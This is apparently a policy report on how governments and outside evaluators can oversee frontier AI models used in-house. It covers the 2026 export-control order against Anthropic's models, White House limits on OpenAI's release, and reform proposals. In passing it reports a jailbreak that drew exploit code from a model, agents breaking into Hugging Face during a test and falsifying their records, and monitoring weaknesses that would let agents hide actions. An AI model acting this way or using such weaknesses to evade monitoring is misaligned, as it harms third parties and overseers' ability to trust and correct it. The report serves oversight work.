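The US government has some compulsory powers outside the testing scheme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The FTC could learn a lot about internal models this way, but it is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, which is different from testing a model before staff or customers use it.

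### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended break-ins. An internal team and then an outside auditor must check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

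The accord mentions training, so it covers part of what happens before release, which the June order does not guarantee. An auditor could hardly judge whether a company's monitoring works during training without seeing records from unreleased models. The accord is less clear about the period after training, when staff start to use a model for their work. If "deployment" includes internal use, the auditor should look at that too, but a company could take the word to mean release to customers.

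In either case, the auditor examines the controls, which may involve reading logs and checking whether alarms went off, but has no right to test the model. An audit could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring worked as designed without showing what the model could do. The company also hires the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. The accord's four points, as Baker Botts lists them, don't require anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them.

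Trump called the accord "morally binding", and there is no formal way to enforce it. It also covers only the companies that signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign, and neither did Safe Superintelligence, whose models may all stay in-house.

The administration has since set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. Only the contracts that the companies sign with the auditors in December can settle which systems and records the auditors may see, so those contracts matter more than the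 accord for the auditors' view of internal models.

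## What happens to oversight when a government restricts access to a model?

In June 2026, the US government twice limited who could use an AI model, a step beyond asking for an early look at one. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models the company had already released, and it asked OpenAI to launch its next model to a small group first. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but while they lasted, far fewer people outside the two companies could examine the models.

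### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong filters against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

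On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

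Export controls normally limit the sale of weapons and sensitive technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, because American rules may treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

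The government's letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. This account comes from a company that wanted the order lifted, and the government at first gave even Anthropic only spoken evidence for its view.

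On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, though it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

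By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It works in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

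This order was the only American rule described so far that directly barred some of a developer's own employees from using a model. But it barred them by nationality, so a foreign safety researcher would have lost access while an American engineer kept it. Anthropic didn't say in its two posts how many employees lost access, or whether the Americans kept using the models for ordinary work. Some work with Fable 5 presumably continued, since the company built and tested the new classifier during those weeks. The order also named only two models, so it didn't affect the others that Anthropic was developing.

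### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's case began with a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026). No law required OpenAI to agree, and officials had not yet designed the framework for the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. But Anthropic's newest models were still offline, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) says that after the Fable episode, AI companies needed to keep the government happy. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the order against Anthropic.

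The stated reason was the model's advanced capabilities. A source quoted in Hadas Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), said both OpenAI and the administration considered it "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is less alarming. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not put together a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below its Critical threshold.

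OpenAI said it limited the launch because the government asked it to, and because no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model, which made a phased release prudent anyway. But Sam Altman wrote that day that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government's request evidently changed the plan, even if OpenAI had its own doubts.

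The preview started on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days later.

OpenAI's announcement does not mention its own staff, and the request concerned only the release. A limit on customers could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began two days after the public launch, because the agents involved were part of OpenAI's own tests. Some of them were running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

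The table shows who could use the models as customers or partners at each point.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the afternoon of 12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Not launched |
| Evening of 12 June to 25 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not launched |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Over 100 US organisations from 26 June | About 20 organisations |
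| 1–8 July | The public | US organisations, with more partners to follow | About 20 organisations |
| From 9 July | The public | Selected partners | The public |

### Who picks the first users?

The White House had objected to a company's choice of users before June. In the spring, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to the first Mythos model and wanted to add roughly 70 more. Officials opposed this on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. One source told the newspaper that officials also objected because more users would take up computing power, which might hamper the government's own use of the model. If that was one of the reasons, the government was acting partly as a customer competing for a scarce product.

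Accounts differ on the government's role in access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. In a memo to staff, Altman reportedly said the government was approving access "customer by customer", which would mean officials could reject customers as well as see the list. News reports, including one from Quartz (2026), then described the public launch in July as approved by the administration. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

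The dispute grew on 17 July, when the broadcaster CNBC published *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had taken new steps to decide which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for its Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had chosen the partners for a similar programme, Daybreak.

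That week, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and companies work together on software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that, according to CNBC's source, the programme would also put the White House in charge of approving early users. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the report, the official said all cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

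The denial is accurate about the law, but it is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 preview, if Altman's memo described the preview correctly. The claim about Gold Eagle has weaker support because it comes from an anonymous source and concerns what the programme would do in future. The Next Web reports government approval of the partner lists as settled, while Reporter.gr describes it only as a possibility.

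Companies that wanted early access had trouble finding out how to get it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that was in great demand among American companies but poorly understood outside the administration.

The choice of early users affects oversight because they are among the few outsiders who can study a model before its public release. A company choosing alone may prefer large customers, and CNBC notes that the early groups often included them. A government may prefer banks, power companies and its own agencies. Neither has much reason to pick a critical researcher who wants to publish their findings. Early users who depend on either for continued access also have a reason to stay quiet about problems.

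### What outsiders could no longer check

The most obvious benefit of a restriction is that it slows misuse. For 19 days, nobody could sign up as a customer and use Fable 5 for an attack. But neither case provides evidence that the restriction prevented an attack. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things, an attacker who knew the technique in Amazon's report could have used one of those instead. The order would have helped much more if someone had been about to find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one.

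The improved classifier is a documented benefit, though a small one if the original weakness was minor. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its order.

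A restriction can also give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. But the order against Anthropic initially took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it for defence, including the American partners, who were not its target. Two weeks later, American organisations got the model back. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* quotes Anthropic as describing them as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". GPT-5.6's early partners got access 13 days before the public, but outsiders don't know their names, so they can't tell whether the partners were defenders or used the time to repair anything.

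The restrictions shut out independent researchers. Anyone who started testing Fable 5 on launch day had about three days before it became unavailable. Invited testers were better off. Anthropic wrote on 30 June, before the model was back, that expert safety researchers were continuing to attack its safeguards, and OpenAI planned to keep outside testers working on GPT-5.6 during the preview. The restrictions therefore stopped the testing that needs no invitation, which developers control least. Anthropic announced a new programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks, but they could use it for Fable 5 only once the model was available again.

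The loss to public knowledge is harder to estimate. Two or three weeks are short compared with the months a company may use a model in-house beforehand, and public testing resumed afterwards. But at the pace Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining scores since early 2026, 13 days now bring roughly as much improvement as three months did before. A preview of that length for every new model would keep the public noticeably further behind, although this is a projection from one launch.

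The companies probably also learned less. OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, but 20 organisations can reveal fewer such problems than millions of users. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempted jailbreaks, but customers produced no new data while the model was offline.

Other governments depended on Washington's decision. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still talking to American officials about access for Glasswing's international partners. According to Axios, the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that foreign leaders at the G7 summit talked about "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, but also knew they couldn't ignore the world's best models.

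The order may also have interrupted official testing abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Taken literally, a ban on all foreign nationals would have covered the institute's British staff, but Anthropic does not mention whether they lost access or were exempted. If a restriction cuts off a foreign testing body, that country has to rely on what the developer or the American government chooses to tell it.

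The US government probably ended up with more information at a time when independent researchers had less. Its experts tested Anthropic's new safeguards, and the company promised them earlier and broader access to future models. OpenAI showed officials its model's capabilities before the launch.

Restricting access to a model may also change developers' incentives, though the evidence for this is thin. Outside testing had led to the order against Anthropic. A developer that fears losing a product over a modest finding may invite fewer testers or ask them to share less. Anthropic instead promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. To avoid restrictions, companies could also keep more models in-house, which requires no approval. People at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing internal-only models by November, but the reports attribute this to the models' dangers rather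 than the events of June.

Restrictions also give customers a reason to look for backup models. The research firm Gartner called the order the first case of a government blocking an AI model that customers were already using, and warned of more, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In the same article, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Chinese models, especially those that users can download and run themselves, will be an attractive backup for some purposes. Outsiders can freely examine these downloadable models, but they learn nothing from them about what American companies are using in-house.

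### Should a government be able to withdraw a model?

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the June order, which it says did not meet that description. It also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models, because nobody knows how to make one fully resistant to jailbreaks.

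Officials and companies have no agreed way to judge when a jailbreak is serious enough for a government to act. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The technique in Amazon's report shows why the weighting would matter. According to Anthropic, it added almost nothing to what other models could do and worked only for a narrow kind of task. But it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it was easy to use and perhaps easy to find. A company and a government could agree on all four scores but weight them differently, and so disagree about a recall. A published scale would at least let outsiders see what they disagreed about.

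According to TechCentral, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and partners abroad.

The administration says it wants early access to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies release models widely. It describes its work with the companies as voluntary collaboration. That description fits the request to OpenAI much better than the order to Anthropic, which was compulsory.

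Some of Trump's allies thought the government had already gone too far. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that America had set out to win the AI race by being pro-innovation and warned that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). He repeated the warning in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. His argument is strongest against long or frequent restrictions, since a rival gains little from a two-week delay.

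Others want the government to have firmer power to recall models, under clear rules. Brad Carson heads Public First, a political fundraising group that supports AI safety. He told CNN that the government may certainly recall dangerous products, including AI models, but he called its handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The word "personalized" probably alludes to Anthropic's history with the administration. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" about three months before the order. Because the government did not explain its reasons in detail, outsiders could not easily judge whether this dispute had influenced the decision.

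Carson's view is close to Anthropic's, and judging by what happened in June, they have the better case. A legal process would let the government act against a company that refused to cooperate, and it would require officials to give reasons that outsiders could check. But the proposals are about products. Anthropic wrote about blocking "deployments", Carson about recalls, and OpenAI about a repeatable process for releases. If a law covered only products, the government could take a dangerous model away from customers while the developer's own staff kept using it.

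## What would make internal models visible enough to oversee?

Before officials could act on a model that stays in-house, they would have to know that it exists and what staff do with it, and most of the reform proposals aim at that. An early set came from Apollo Research. Stix and colleagues recommended that companies do five things:

- test models for scheming before internal use, and have safeguards ready
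- decide who may use which internal models, and under what conditions
- set up a board and a separate team to oversee internal deployment
- share information about internal models with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies
- plan with governments for emergencies

Stix and colleagues compare the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Only the last two would give outsiders any information. The others would improve a company's control over its models, but the public would have to take the company's word that they worked. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy supplies and help with security in exchange for information.

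Seven proposals are now under discussion in some form, and they differ in who learns what, and how early.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before internal use | Dangerous abilities, signs of deception | The company, unless it has to pass the results on | Before staff start using the model |
| Register of internal models | That a model exists and roughly how much the company uses it | A regulator | When training or use passes a threshold |
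| System card for internal models | Abilities, test results, safeguards | Cleared staff and government agencies | Before internal use |
| Safety case | Why the company thinks a training run is safe | Reviewers inside the company, perhaps also outside | Before a large run |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company trains, tests and monitors its models | The evaluators, then the public in redacted form | While the work is going on |
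| Audit | Whether the company follows its own rules | The board, sometimes a regulator | At intervals, looking back |
| Stronger incident reports | Failures and near misses | A regulator and the victims | Days after the company notices |

### Testing before staff use a model

METR wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Companies could then find a serious hazard before hundreds of employees and their agents had access to the model.

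Tests run earlier miss the same problems as tests run later. OpenAI's tests missed its long-running model's behaviour, which came to light only when staff used the model. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Testing earlier therefore helps only if the sandbox contains the model.

Tests would slow research down, which is the usual objection to them. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each generation of models and has to test each one for 14 days before staff can use it. If nobody did any useful work during the tests, each generation would take 104 days and progress would be about 13 per cent slower. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

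Weekly updates are harder to deal with, because testers who spent two weeks on each one would keep falling behind. Kwon and Casper suggest reassessing a model after triggers such as signs of sophisticated deception, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents. Companies might train their models to pass the tests, and someone would have to keep the list of triggers up to date.

### When does internal use begin?

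Any rule about internal use has to specify when it applies, which is difficult because companies can describe almost any work as research. Kwon and Casper offer two options. A rule could depend on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. Or a rule could apply once the company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. Regulators could check that more easily, though a huge harmless job, such as sorting documents, might reach the threshold before a small dangerous one did.

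A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed a simpler test, under which at least one person at METR must have access to a model once ten people at the company can use it. This test would be easy to apply because it only requires counting users. But the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in had so few human users that it might never have reached the threshold. A threshold based on computing power would have been more likely to catch it.

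### A register and a system card

A register of internal models would be the easiest reform. New York and Illinois are about to register developers, and could also list each company's models above the size threshold, with the date each was first used internally and a rough number of users and agents. Officials could keep the list without technical expertise and use it to ask about a particular model.

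The register would show only that a model exists. A company that retrains a model every week and splits it into versions for different teams could enter one model or fifty, so the rule would have to define which changes need a new entry. A company could also leave a model out, and officials might not find out unless an employee told them.

Overseers could learn the details of an internal model from a system card, which Stix and colleagues want companies to write before internal deployment and share with selected staff and government agencies. California's confidential summaries are a less detailed version of this, and Kwon and Casper list what would make them useful: the underlying test data and methods, criteria for an adequate assessment, and a set procedure for when a company reports a worrying ability. A system card would still be out of date within weeks unless the company wrote a new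 one after each large change.

Someone also has to understand the card. California had one science adviser for its summaries, and detailed test data would make that adviser's job harder. Kwon and Casper accept that governments would need secure facilities and qualified staff, but point out that bank, nuclear and drug regulators have both. A state that can't afford them could pay an outside laboratory to read the cards.

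### How much should the public see?

Disclosing information about a model can make the model less safe, because thieves can use the information too. METR compares the right approach to that of security researchers who find a software flaw, who first tell the people who can fix it and publish later. But people can only protect themselves against abilities they know about. METR gives the example of an unreleased image generator that makes perfectly realistic photographs. If the public doesn't know it exists, people won't know to be suspicious of pictures, and anyone with access can fool them.

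Anthropic's redactions from METR's report on the company's research speed are a harder case. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His worry that the details would help others go faster may well be justified. That is a reason to keep them from competitors, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an official bound to secrecy.

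The public should learn that a model exists, when staff began using it and what independent reviewers concluded. Officials should also get the test data. Nobody outside the company should get the training methods unless an assessment depends on them.

### What drug regulators see before a trial

Drug regulation shows that a regulator can know about a product years before it goes on sale without telling the public. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it normally files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains animal test results, manufacturing details and the trial protocol, which sets out who will get the drug, at what dose and with what safety checks. The company must then wait 30 days before starting the trial, and if the FDA sees an unreasonable risk, it can prevent the trial from starting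 by imposing a clinical hold.

During the trial, the company has to tell the FDA about serious and unexpected suspected side effects within 15 days, or within 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. It also has to file significant changes to the protocol before making them. The FDA normally doesn't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public.

The FDA's process answers part of the objection about trade secrets, because drug companies guard theirs just as closely. It gives the government 30 days, starting from a compulsory filing made before the first person takes the drug. The American testing scheme for AI also gives the government 30 days, but it is voluntary and counts the days back from a planned release.

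The comparison with drug trials fails in several places. The first dose of a drug is an obvious event, but a model can gradually go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding that it should. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial, whereas a company that retrained its model every week would have to file a change every week. An untested drug does little harm in storage, but OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet during training. A rule modelled on the FDA's that applied only once an employee first used a model would have missed that. The FDA also has decades of experience using animal tests to predict effects in people. Nobody can yet predict as confidently how a model will behave outside a sandbox from how it behaves inside one.

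### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a specific step.

The work that Apollo Research has agreed to do at OpenAI shows what such an argument could look like. As quoted by thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developer:

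- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks by red teamers do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did plan it, the reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim is a safeguard in case another is wrong. If the tests are too weak, the records of internal use may still reveal a problem. But the claims can also fail together. A model that hid its reasoning well would weaken the fourth claim and make the evidence for the third much less reliable, because staff look for attempted subversion partly by reading that reasoning. The behavior of the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face would have been evidence against the first claim, since training had reinforced some of their probing.

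A company can't test a model before training it, so its safety case for a large training run has to rest on earlier models, forecasts, and its plans for responding if something goes wrong partway through. Earlier models are an unreliable guide, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. A company could reduce this problem by setting points during the run at which it must stop and check whether the safety case still holds.

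A safety case is also easy to write badly, because the people writing it want the run to go ahead and so look for evidence that it is safe. Unless someone with no stake in the run tries to refute it, the safety case may do little more than record the company's confidence. A regulator would gain most from seeing the objections raised and how the company answered them.

### Embedded evaluators since September

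Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay of 12 September that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access".

Both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. On 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication, according to the same Reuters article. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports.

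Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, also raised doubts. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators had published an open letter opposing this sort of commercial tie.

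The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds. OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later. The known terms vary a great deal:

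| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
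| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and the company's alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing models from the inside during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

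METR is to work at OpenAI too, but only on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this is narrower than what METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models matters most for oversight. The public can learn about a released model in other ways, but an evaluator's report may be the only independent account of a model that is never released.

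OpenAI also restricts evaluators' contact with its employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list, and that none of the four evaluators can read the company's Slack. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers know where information is missing.

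Some employees may keep quiet anyway. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who, it says, had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them think they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem will have heard both accounts.

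thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. That is the question a regulator would probably ask first.

### Does this much access reveal anything new?

METR's earlier work suggests that outside evaluators can learn things from a company's internal data that its public reports don't show. For its report on Anthropic's research speed, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its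 mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the researchers could not disclose what the company had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

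The companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can take steps to protect secrets without giving the company a say over their conclusions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff. In the exercise at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

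Outside access also takes the company some work, often mundane. A commenter on the forum post about external evaluators, who seems to have been involved in an early collaboration between METR and Anthropic, recalled that it was hard just to keep a model running with the right access controls while Anthropic rebuilt its systems. A permanent arrangement should be less trouble than setting up access again for each test.

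### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Employee-level access has a close precedent in nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally stationed at least two full-time resident inspectors at every site with an operating reactor. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular plant employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Kwon and Casper add that inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Inspectors also walk around the plant, attend meetings, watch maintenance and notice small signs of trouble that never get into a formal report. The NRC rotates inspectors between sites so that they don't become too friendly with the operator, and it publishes most of its inspection reports.

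METR's staff at Anthropic work on site and have much of the access that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector has, but not the same authority or independence. The inspector's agency can order a reactor to shut down, and the operator can neither choose the inspector nor end the arrangement. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. If it finds something alarming, it can tell Anthropic and then the public, but it can't make the company stop. OpenAI's evaluators will leave after weeks or months.

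Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with decades of practice. He works for a security vendor, but the volume of material is a real problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and one of the researchers complained that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident.

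Two inspectors can oversee a nuclear plant because its licence specifies which equipment has to work and within what limits. If they find a pump out of order, they know at once that something is wrong. AI developers have no such licence, so evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as normal in a company whose models and tools change every few weeks.

The comparison with nuclear inspection has other limits. A copy of a model can run in any suitable data centre, while a reactor stays in one place. Inspecting a reactor exposes few valuable secrets, because the operator's competitors mostly know how it works. Reactors also don't alter their own instruments, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records.

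### Audits and the records behind them

The main weakness of yearly audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, is that an internal model may change many times between them. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep continuous records of test results, incidents and changes to a model, which officials could inspect periodically. An auditor could then see, for example, that a model got a new tool in March and that nobody reassessed the model afterwards.

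Overseers need to be able to trust the records of what internal models do. METR warned in October that AI systems might cover up their misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as their other security systems. At a minimum, agents should be unable to change the logs of their own actions.

Some company leaders want stronger checks than an audit. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for laws requiring qualified third parties to test models in four areas, including automated AI research. He also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. He based the proposal on the inspection of aircraft before they enter service. Inspection before release is too late for automated research, because models begin to speed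 up research when staff use them in-house.

Audits will change little unless violations carry penalties. The penalties Kwon and Casper list are fines proportional to revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies with the rules for internal ones, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal models can do. A release ban would hurt OpenAI but not a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell, while personal liability would affect executives at both. All three penalties depend on someone detecting the violation, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

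### Stronger incident reports

Under the American state laws, a company rarely has to report an incident unless someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has become more likely. A stronger rule would also cover near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no significant harm. It would apply during training and evaluation as well as in use, and the reporting deadline would start when anyone at the company noticed the incident. The company would have to warn any victim as well as the regulator.

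A short monthly form for minor incidents would remove most of the burden of frequent reporting, which companies would otherwise object to. OpenAI's long-running model alone produced several incidents that might need to be reported. A regulator could also learn a lot from a sudden rise in the number of minor incidents.

A company's report gives its first understanding of what happened, which may be wrong, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was. In July, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate serious cases, and described the questions they should answer and the access they would need. According to Tom's Guide, the researchers would read transcripts, interview staff and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover the training.

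Kwon and Casper point out that incident reports show a regulator the failures but not the ordinary operation that came before them. Officials therefore have nothing to compare the failures with, however soon the reports are due.

### Two proposals and two cases

The incidents at Hugging Face and at Australia's Medicare portal provide a rough test of stronger incident reporting and embedded evaluators. A stronger reporting rule could require a report within 72 hours after any employee notices that an agent has gone beyond its permitted limits.

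Before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, OpenAI staff had noticed trouble at least three times:

| What staff noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
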